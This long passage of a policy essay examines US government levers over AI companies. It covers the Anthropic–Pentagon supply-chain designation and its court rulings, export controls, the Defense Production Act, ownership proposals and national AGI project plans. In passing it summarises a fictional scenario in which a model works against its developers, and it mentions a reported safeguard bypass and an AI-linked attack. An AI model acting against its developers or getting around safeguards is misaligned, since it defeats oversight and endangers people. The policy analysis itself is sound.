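Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and banned military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the undersecretary handling the negotiations, emailed Amodei about the contract, saying they were "very close". Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive such a designation (Thubron, *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*).

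### Two courts, two answers

The department had used two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

The California case concerned section 3252 of the military code, which defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled them unlawful on 27 August. She found that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it. She also found that the department and its cloud providers tested each new model before use. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand.

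The Washington case concerned section 4713 of the public contracts code, part of a 2018 supply-chain law. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that the statute covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate a technology, not just an adversary. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the statute depended "on what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not count a contractor's "honest and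 upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, as ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The rulings differ in large part because the statutes differ, and the D.C. majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. But Lin thought the government was retaliating for speech, while the majority thought it was reacting to a refusal of contract terms. Lin's findings are strongest against the fear that Anthropic could tamper with a model after delivery, whereas the majority was concerned with limits that Anthropic might train into a model before delivery. Testing would reveal some of these limits, but nobody can test every situation that might arise in a war.

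On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a forecast.

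In the meantime, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own work and from the work contractors do for it. In September it planned to move all its classified work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Civilian agencies can still buy from the company. By 1 December Anthropic was offering Claude Mythos 5.2, its cybersecurity model, to vetted security teams across the American public sector through Amazon's government cloud, according to *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (unwire.hk, 2026).

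### Who should decide on military uses

The Pentagon maintains that officials who answer to voters should decide how the country fights, within the law. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

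Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He objected to using Claude in autonomous weapons because he considered it not reliable enough. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

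Anthropic's argument about weapons is a manufacturer's warning about its own product, and the department would be unwise to ignore it. Anthropic's argument about surveillance is a political judgement, on which a company has no more authority than anyone else, although it can still decline to take part. The Pentagon has a good case that a commander should not have to negotiate with a supplier during an operation. But that is a reason to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed the department was free to do, and Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. The attempt to stop other companies from doing business with Anthropic is much harder to justify.

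OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions (Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If those terms are binding, the department has accepted limits much like the ones it called unacceptable from Anthropic. In a leaked memo, Amodei reportedly dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". Outsiders would need to see the full contracts to judge how far they restrict the Pentagon.

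### The government's levers

Through procurement, a government can set conditions for any company that wants its business, as Hegseth did with the "any lawful use" clause. Its influence grows with how much the company needs the contract, and Anthropic could afford to turn down $200 million. A government can also end its relationship with a company through normal procurement procedures, which Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, contrasts with the rarely used supply-chain statute that the department chose.

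The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the government require a company to accept a national defence order and fill it before other customers' orders. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. But the regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it did not sell an unrestricted Claude. Hegseth did not carry out his threat, so no court decided whether the government can use the DPA to make a company retrain a model. Most of the act expires unless Congress periodically renews it.

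The DPA also lets the government demand reports, records and testimony. Biden used this power in his 2023 executive order to require reports on large training runs. Officials can use the power to learn what a company is building but not to make the company change it, and the information they demand has to serve the purposes of the act. A reporting rule created by executive order can also end when the order is revoked, as Biden's did.

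Export controls gave the government its most direct power over a frontier model in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order covered foreigners who worked for Anthropic and calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone (EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

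The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that, according to Anthropic, officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and had received no detailed written evidence for the government's view. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

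The government can use export controls to stop a company from providing a model, but not to make it provide one. The other limits on these controls are weak. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests that the directive probably rested on a power to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The Commerce Department had not published the directive, so outsiders could not check how a concern about software vulnerabilities fitted that power. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from most ordinary court review, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim.

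A company needs a facility security clearance to do classified work, and its staff need personal ones. In return, the government can require background checks, secure buildings and limits on foreign influence. Courts rarely second-guess a refusal to grant a clearance, following the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). But clearances give the government little power over a company that does no classified work. Anthropic's two restrictions were already in place when it received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Lin treated this as evidence that the department had not previously seen the restrictions as a security risk.

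A government blacklist harms a company mainly by driving away its other customers. After the February announcements, more than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. The designation's legal reach was much narrower than Hegseth had announced. Government lawyers told Lin that the section 3252 designation did not stop defence contractors from using Claude for other clients, or even from using it under a general licence to write software for the department's national security systems (*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*). But customers may leave before government lawyers concede this, and they may not return even if the company later wins in court.

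### Why the president cannot simply seize a company

The leading case on seizure is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, from 1952. During the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman feared a shortage of steel for weapons. He ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers were to keep running them on the government's behalf. No statute authorised the seizure, and Truman relied on his general powers as president and commander-in-chief.

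The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three, less than two months after the seizure. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to act must come from a statute or from the Constitution. No statute allowed the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power in 1947. Being commander-in-chief in a foreign war did not entitle Truman to take private property at home to keep factories running.

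Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual guide. He described three situations:

1. The president acts with Congress's authorisation, and his power is at its greatest.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, and the outcome depends on the circumstances.
3. The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, and his power is at its "lowest ebb".

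Jackson put the steel seizure in the third group.

A president who seized an AI company or its models by executive order today would have a similar problem. The original DPA included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. The priority orders that remain let the government buy ahead of others, but not take over a company. Congress could pass a new seizure law, but the Fifth Amendment would then require the government to pay the owners.

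*Youngstown* gives AI companies much less protection from the other levers, because Congress has authorised most of them in broad terms. The D.C. Circuit's ruling is an example of Jackson's first situation. The majority held that Hegseth had stayed within both the 2018 law and the Constitution (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Even Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on free speech, fair procedure and the wording of the statute, rejected its claim that Trump's directive had violated the separation of powers.

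### The soft nationalisation thesis

In 2024 some AI governance researchers predicted that the US government would take control of frontier AI gradually, through soft nationalisation. They thought a full takeover was unlikely because the industry was too large, too dependent on private money and too closely tied to the rest of the economy. As AI became more important to national security, they expected officials to take ownership only as a last resort and to rely instead on a combination of smaller measures, including inspections, clearances, export controls, approval of training runs and perhaps seats on company boards.

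The events of 2026 support part of the thesis. The government took several measures against one company within four months and never tried to own it. The June export order also fits the thesis well, because officials acted on a security concern about a new model and overrode the company's decision to release it.

The February measures fit much less well. Blacklisting pushed Anthropic out of defence work, which left the Pentagon with less influence over its models. The measures arose from a dispute over contract terms and, according to Lin's findings, a wish to punish a critic, not from a jump in capabilities. Government control did not increase steadily either. Lin struck down some of the measures, Commerce withdrew its order after 18 days, and Anthropic kept its two restrictions throughout.

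The thesis is also hard to disprove, because almost any government action could count as a step towards soft nationalisation. An early objection to the term was that governments contract with and inspect most industries without anyone calling it nationalisation. A stricter test is whether officials make decisions that the company would otherwise make. By that test, the government controlled the availability of two Anthropic models for 18 days in June, but not what the company trained.

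This may understate the effect on other companies. Seventeen former national security officials warned the D.C. Circuit that developers could not keep their safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). If a rival quietly drops a restriction to avoid Anthropic's treatment, the government gains some control without any order or lawsuit. OpenAI's published limits suggest this has not happened everywhere.

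### If the researchers leave

One objection to coercion is that researchers can quit even if the government gives their company orders. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, so a researcher who does not want to build weapons can resign. If enough researchers left, the company might no longer know how to build the next model.

Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, even though it was their competitor, which is some evidence of discontent. But signing a brief is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job, so it does not show how many people would leave.

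However, a government may only want a model that already exists, and researchers who resigned would not take it with them. Lin found that Claude runs on the department's systems without Anthropic's involvement and that the company had no technical means to enforce its usage policy, which was purely contractual. Many of the researchers who resigned would presumably join another American company, which the government could also approach. The government could also offer better pay or try to restrict researchers' travel, although a travel ban would face legal challenges and might drive away foreign recruits.

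The reply works for existing models but much less well for new ones. Lin also found that Anthropic cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a replacement. To remove a refusal that came from training, the Pentagon would probably need people who knew how to do so without damaging the model. A model that the government took one year could be well behind the frontier the next. Coercion is therefore more likely to work for a short emergency than for a years-long research programme. The June export order shows that a government can also make such a programme harder for itself, since a rule against access by foreign employees could keep a company's own researchers away from its best models.

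### Policy priorities

Congress could state in the DPA whether a priority order can require a company to retrain a model or remove a safeguard. If it allows such orders, it could require the president to identify the emergency, explain why no other supplier would do, and accept an end date. Export orders against a model could expire after a few weeks unless officials publish their reasons, leaving out classified details. These limits would sacrifice some speed and secrecy, which officials may need if a model turns out to be dangerous. A short order that takes effect at once and then expires would preserve most of both. Anthropic has proposed a blocking power and wants it to follow a transparent process set out in statute.

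Section 3252 already requires the defense secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available and to notify Congress. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not describe any alternatives he had considered. Congress could require a real explanation and give the company a chance to answer before a designation takes effect, with an exception for urgent threats. Court review also needs to be faster, since the D.C. Circuit took more than six months to rule, even on an expedited schedule, while customers were deciding within days whether to drop Anthropic. Judges could hear classified evidence in private, and Congress could extend this kind of review to export orders.

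Congress could settle the questions that the Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing over, such as whether a weapon may select and attack people without human approval, and how far agencies may use AI to combine data about Americans. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. A statute would bind the department whichever supplier it used, whereas officials can now avoid one company's restriction by moving the work to another. The statute might be looser than Anthropic's terms, so companies should remain free to refuse work that the law allows.

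## Proposals for public ownership of AI companies

In 2026 American politicians, executives and commentators proposed that the federal government own part or all of the leading AI companies. Their proposals ranged from a 5% stake in OpenAI to full nationalisation. By early December only one had become a bill, and no one had announced a government stake in OpenAI or Anthropic.

### What was proposed and what was only said

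Altman reportedly suggested a government stake to the Trump administration in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. On 5 June 2026 Trump told reporters that the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). The two sides had not agreed on any terms.

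Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, went further and introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders' AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026) calls it the first federal legislation to give the public a stake in AI. The bill's official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes a one-time tax of 50% of a company's equity, paid in shares. The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business within 90 days. The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund, and a seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares.

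Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before that Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats could reintroduce it in the next Congress, but Trump could veto it.

The 5% proposal became public on 2 July, when the *Financial Times* reported "early conversations" between OpenAI and the administration. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) reports that OpenAI suggested every leading American developer give 5% of its equity to a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth. Congress might have to approve the arrangement. No other developer publicly agreed to take part, and a source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration, according to CoinGape's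 *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

In an autumn interview with *TIME*, Trump rejected nationalising the leading labs but said "I might" when asked about shares in OpenAI and Anthropic (TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*). It was commentators who called for full nationalisation. The journalist Spencer Ackerman argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (30 October 2026) that a few oligarchs should not control such a dangerous technology. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he added that the owners should receive nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act. But that act no longer allows seizures, and even if it did, the Constitution would require payment. In November Robert Reich, a former labour secretary, urged Democrats to prepare to nationalise SpaceX and its satellite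 internet service, Starlink, according to Goble, who opposes the idea in *Socialism Promises Equality. Fascism Demands Obedience. Both Oppose Liberty*.

During the debate, Anthropic sold 980 million shares to investors and listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. A future government that wanted to nationalise the company would now have to deal with far more owners.

### The Intel precedent

Trump's model for a stake is the government's purchase of 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 for $8.9 billion. The government paid with grants it had awarded to Intel but not yet handed over. It received no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also got an option to buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. The option discourages Intel from selling the factories, which the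 government wants to keep under American control, and leaves the rest of the business to Intel's managers.

The purchase has been profitable so far. The stake peaked at $61 billion and was worth about $41 billion in late October 2026, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. One successful investment is weak evidence of how shares in AI developers would perform.

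It is also unclear how freely Intel agreed. Days before announcing the deal, Trump called for its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. He then suggested the stake to Tan, who accepted. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that the administration acquired its stakes without approval from Congress, which had authorised the 2008 bank rescues. Democrats are expected to investigate the stakes in 2027. Trump has reportedly considered taking a stake in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, although he said in November that he was worried about the legal issues.

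### Claims on profits and votes on decisions

An ordinary share gives its owner a claim on the company's profits and a vote at shareholder meetings. Shareholders use their votes mainly to elect directors. The directors appoint the chief executive, who decides what to train and release. An owner of 5% can be outvoted at every stage. A shareholder has even less influence at OpenAI, because a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors under the company's 2025 restructuring.

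A government can also own one of these rights without the other. Non-voting shares give it part of the profits but no vote. The "golden share" that the U.S. government obtained in U.S. Steel lets it veto certain decisions, such as plant closures, but gives it no meaningful share of the profits.

Sen. Bernie Sanders has proposed a commission that would hold exactly half of the shareholder votes in AI companies. It could block any decision that needed a majority of shareholders, but it would need the support of at least one other shareholder to pass anything. Sanders's office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the commission would use its votes to stop decisions that hurt the American people. Most decisions about training never reach a shareholder vote, however, so the commission would probably have to work through the directors it helped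 to elect.

### What the stakes would be worth

OpenAI raised money at a valuation of $852 billion in March 2026. It reportedly sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion in September but settled for $1.25 trillion in November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. Anthropic's market value was about $1.63 trillion on 3 December, as CNA reported in *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

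| Public share | OpenAI, March ($852 billion) | OpenAI, sought in September ($1.4 trillion) | OpenAI, November ($1.25 trillion) | Anthropic, 3 December ($1.63 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $42.6 billion | $70 billion | $62.5 billion | $81.5 billion |
| 50% | $426 billion | $700 billion | $625 billion | $815 billion |
| 100% | $852 billion | $1.4 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $1.63 trillion |

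At the November valuation, 5% of OpenAI is worth about $184 for each of some 340 million Americans, although Trump said of the public, "It would make 'em rich" (Hale, 2026). If a fund paid out 5% of its value each year, each person would receive about $9 a year, or about $21 if the fund also held 5% of Anthropic.

Sanders's office estimates that his fund would be worth $7 trillion, enough to pay everyone just over $1,000 a year. Since the fund would hold half of each company's stock, the companies would have to be worth $14 trillion in total. OpenAI and Anthropic together account for about a fifth of that at their latest valuations, so most of the fund's value would have to come from other companies, such as chipmakers and the AI businesses of large technology firms.

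Paying the dividend would also be difficult, because companies that lose money rarely pay cash to shareholders. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. The fund might therefore have to sell shares to pay the public. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, its half of each company would shrink to about a quarter in 14 years, reducing its voting power.

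Buying both OpenAI and Anthropic outright would cost about $2.9 trillion at their latest valuations. The price would probably be higher, because Anthropic's valuation appears to exclude shares that employees and others are entitled to but do not yet hold. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei and six co-founders own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the listing price of $83 a share. This implies roughly 18 billion shares in all, which would cost $2.2 trillion at the 3 December price of $122.18. The two companies together would then cost nearly $3.5 trillion, plus any premium needed to persuade owners to sell.

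Even the lower figure is almost 100 times the roughly $30 billion that Mint reports for all of the administration's equity deals. The government would also take on Anthropic's nearly $900 billion in computing commitments. A law letting officials block a dangerous training run would cost very little by comparison.

### Sharing the gains

Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so its wealth should benefit everyone. The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett add that modern AI grew out of decades of publicly funded research. *Who should own AI?* in The Business Times sets out their case, then rejects most of it.

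Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, prefers broad-based taxes to public ownership (*The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Taxes apply to every profitable company without making the state an owner. But a company can be worth a trillion dollars for years before it has much profit to tax, and its early investors can sell their shares in the meantime. Publicly owned shares would give citizens part of the company's increase in value.

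They would also expose citizens to losses, because a fall in share values would shrink the fund and the payments that people had come to expect. Sanders's office says the companies would bear such losses, not the government, but this is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares.

### Accountability and political control

Supporters also want the public to have a say in decisions that a few executives now make. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) defend government stakes because of what they call civic dividends. Under Sanders's bill, the president would choose the commissioners from a list Congress supplies, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party.

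Opponents fear officials would use this power for political ends. Thierer warns of damage to free speech, and Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, fears that a state could use its shares to make models serve ideological control. The worry is realistic after the blacklisting of Anthropic, which a federal judge found to be punishment for criticism. The White House also helped reinstate Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, without owning any of the company. Voting shares would give a president who already pressures companies another way to do so.

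The bill's party limit would help, but its instructions to the commission are vague. Commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. If an unsafe model were about to earn a struggling company billions of dollars, the commissioners would have to choose between safety and solvency, and the bill's summary does not rank them.

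### Safety and slower research

Baig and Annett compare AI to nuclear technology, which governments control because people can use it for both power stations and bombs. The Business Times replies that a state can restrict access to uranium but cannot recall models that people have already downloaded. It also expects state-owned laboratories to be slower and to produce less capable AI, though it accepts that the case for control is strongest for frontier models. The nuclear comparison works better for training new models than for models already in circulation, because training requires large data centres that officials can find.

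Slower research is part of the appeal of public ownership for Sanders, who wants Americans to be able to slow AI down. If the danger comes from building powerful models too quickly, some delay is worthwhile. But a publicly owned company that slowed down alone could lose its lead to a private or foreign rival. A 5% stake without voting rights would neither slow research nor make it safer.

Safety is a reason for governments to control how AI models are trained and released, which they can do without owning the companies that develop them. A state laboratory could just as easily have run OpenAI's test that led to the Hugging Face attack. A safety law would cover every developer, including those in which the government held no shares.

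### A regulator with shares

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told CBS News that when the government holds stakes in companies, "the referee now has a personal stake in the teams". If a safety order delayed a model and reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth, the government would lose about $6 billion on a 5% stake and $62.5 billion on a 50% stake, at the November valuation. Officials might therefore hesitate to issue the order.

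A public shareholding gives the government a financial interest in particular companies. Defenders of public stakes could reply that governments already profit from the companies they regulate through taxes, but tax revenue comes from the whole economy. Under OpenAI's proposal, the government would own 5% of every leading developer, so it would have less reason to favour one over another. It would still have a reason to protect them all from newcomers and from rules that slowed the whole industry.

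AI companies may see an advantage in a small government stake. Kalash observes that it could be cheaper for them than strict regulation or a forced break-up, and calls it "political insurance". The Decoder adds that a government with shares in a failing AI company would have an incentive to rescue it with taxpayers' money.

### Policy priorities

If Congress wants the public to own shares in AI companies, it should keep the body that holds them separate from the agencies that regulate the companies. The Intel deal would be a bad model because the Commerce Department made it, and that department also houses CAISI and issued June's export order against Anthropic. Kalash recommends holding any stake in a separate public fund, outside the ministries that regulate or buy AI, and ruling out special treatment in competition, liability, safety and procurement law. Congress could also bar the fund's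 managers from contacting safety officials about pending decisions, and require the fund to publish its holdings.

Congress should also decide who votes the shares before the government acquires any. Kalash would cap or suspend the votes. At Intel, the government must usually vote with the board, which keeps officials out of management but protects directors from other shareholders who may have good reasons to remove them. The fund could instead vote its shares in the same proportions as the other shareholders, which would leave the result unchanged. A statute could list a few exceptions, such as a sale to a foreign buyer, and specify who decides in those cases.

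Kim notes in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that some advocates would go further and give the government a golden share with a veto when public safety is in danger. The veto could stop a release that would never be put to an ordinary shareholder vote, but only at companies that had issued the share.

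## Proposals for a single US government project

A national AGI project would replace the leading AI companies with one programme, whereas they would still race each other if the government only held shares in them. The government would bring together the best researchers, models and chips, and decide what to train and who could use the results. It could buy the companies, but most proposals rely on contracts instead, which would save it the roughly $3 trillion needed to buy OpenAI and Anthropic alone.

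### Three versions of the project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on controlling superhuman AI at OpenAI, published the best-known proposal in his 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. The essay contains much speculation, as Axios noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). Aschenbrenner had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he had a financial interest in his forecasts.

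In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the leading labs will merge more or less voluntarily. They would form a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, under defence contracts like those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. The government would keep military uses for itself. Companies could develop civilian uses once the initial danger had passed, much as Boeing built bombers for the air force before using the technology in the 707 airliner.

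Aschenbrenner wants the project to have a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no chief executive could decide alone how to use a superintelligence. He also suggests that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials. By contrast, the leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid it from most of Congress and from the vice president.

Aschenbrenner presents this mainly as a forecast. He expects some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, after a frightening demonstration such as an AI that hacks critical systems by itself. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was fairly close to this, and the US government responded with a voluntary accord and an advisory task force. However, he expects officials to be slow, as they were with atomic research, when they gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 at first and did not begin a full-scale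 effort until December 1941. His forecast could still come true, but the muted response in 2026 is evidence against his claim that a project is inevitable.

The second proposal is much less detailed. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. The commission made two specific requests, which the newsletter Hyperdimensional quotes. It asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and it asked that the defence secretary give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority for defence orders.

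Neither step would merge any companies or put anyone in charge of them. Despite its name, the programme would mostly give private companies money and priority access to supplies. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that the commission stressed public-private partnerships and offered no specific investment strategy. According to Hyperdimensional, the passage read like an insertion into a report about something else.

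*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a more gradual route. A leading company, "OpenBrain", stays private but takes on defence contracts. After China steals one of its models, officials become closely involved in the company's security. When a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest model is probably working against its developers, the government sets up a joint committee of officials and company leaders to oversee the company. In one ending, the committee keeps racing, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee slows down and the president uses the Defense Production Act to transfer most of the rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain; humanity survives, but a handful of people control a superintelligence.

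It is uncertain whether a president could do this. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the act gives the president some authority over the distribution of essential materials. If the government used this authority to take up the supply of chips, it might prevent private training runs without formally banning them. But lawyers disagree about how far this authority extends without approval from Congress or the courts.

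### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is a US government programme to speed up scientific research with AI, though it could be mistaken for a national AGI project. Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order that compares its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The Energy Department is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in a single platform for work on problems such as fusion and new materials. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

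The Genesis Mission is a Department of Energy science programme that uses AI, and the companies involved continue to own their models and decide what to train. It could still make a national project easier to start, because the department already has secure sites, scientists with clearances and working relationships with the main developers.

### The Manhattan Project in numbers

The Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. At its peak it took 0.4% of American GDP, which would now be about $100 billion a year, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. The second figure is much larger because the American economy has grown far faster than prices since the 1940s.

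Private companies already spend more than this on AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware article from that year, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That is more than 2% of American GDP and about seven times the Manhattan Project's peak spending, scaled to today's economy. Some of the money goes abroad or pays for things other than AI, but even half of it would be several times the scaled Manhattan Project figure.

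The government had to pay for the atomic bomb because no private customer wanted enriched uranium in 1942. A national AI project, by contrast, would take over work that customers and investors already fund. If it took all the AI companies' chips for research, it would cut off much of the revenue that pays for new ones, and taxpayers would have to make up the difference. Letting the companies keep selling AI services would preserve that revenue but leave the project with fewer chips.

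Staffing would also differ. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom built or ran its plants without knowing what the plants were for. Aschenbrenner's core team would be only a few hundred people, who would understand the work well. They would be easier to vet and guard, but the project could lose much of its expertise if a few dozen of them resigned.

### Protection against spies

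Supporters of a national project argue that private companies cannot keep their models safe from foreign governments. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and secure such a project, claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Aschenbrenner thinks security alone justifies a government project. Researchers would have to accept extreme vetting and constant monitoring, and the government would guard the data centres. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND research finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

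This is a strong argument for government help, but companies could receive that help without merging. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that the government could provide or require strong security at several companies. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to spend on each. It would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would try harder to get in and might start earlier.

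Forethought expects a merger to protect better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the resources and motive to keep trying. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that even the Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union. They add that tight security could deter talented researchers, and that putting the whole project in one place would make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

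### Fewer rivals at home

A merger would also end the race between American companies. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be able to give up some of its lead over China for safety, for instance by delaying a training run for three months when test results look ambiguous. A private company that did this alone could fall behind a competitor. Hastings-Woodhouse sees the same advantage, since a single project could set one list of danger thresholds without the risk that a less careful American company would ignore them.

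Forethought thinks a single project would reduce racing, but that the benefit may be small. Teams inside the project could still compete with each other, and regulation could slow a race between companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because companies scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible. A merger would remove these incentives to improve safety as well as the harmful incentives.

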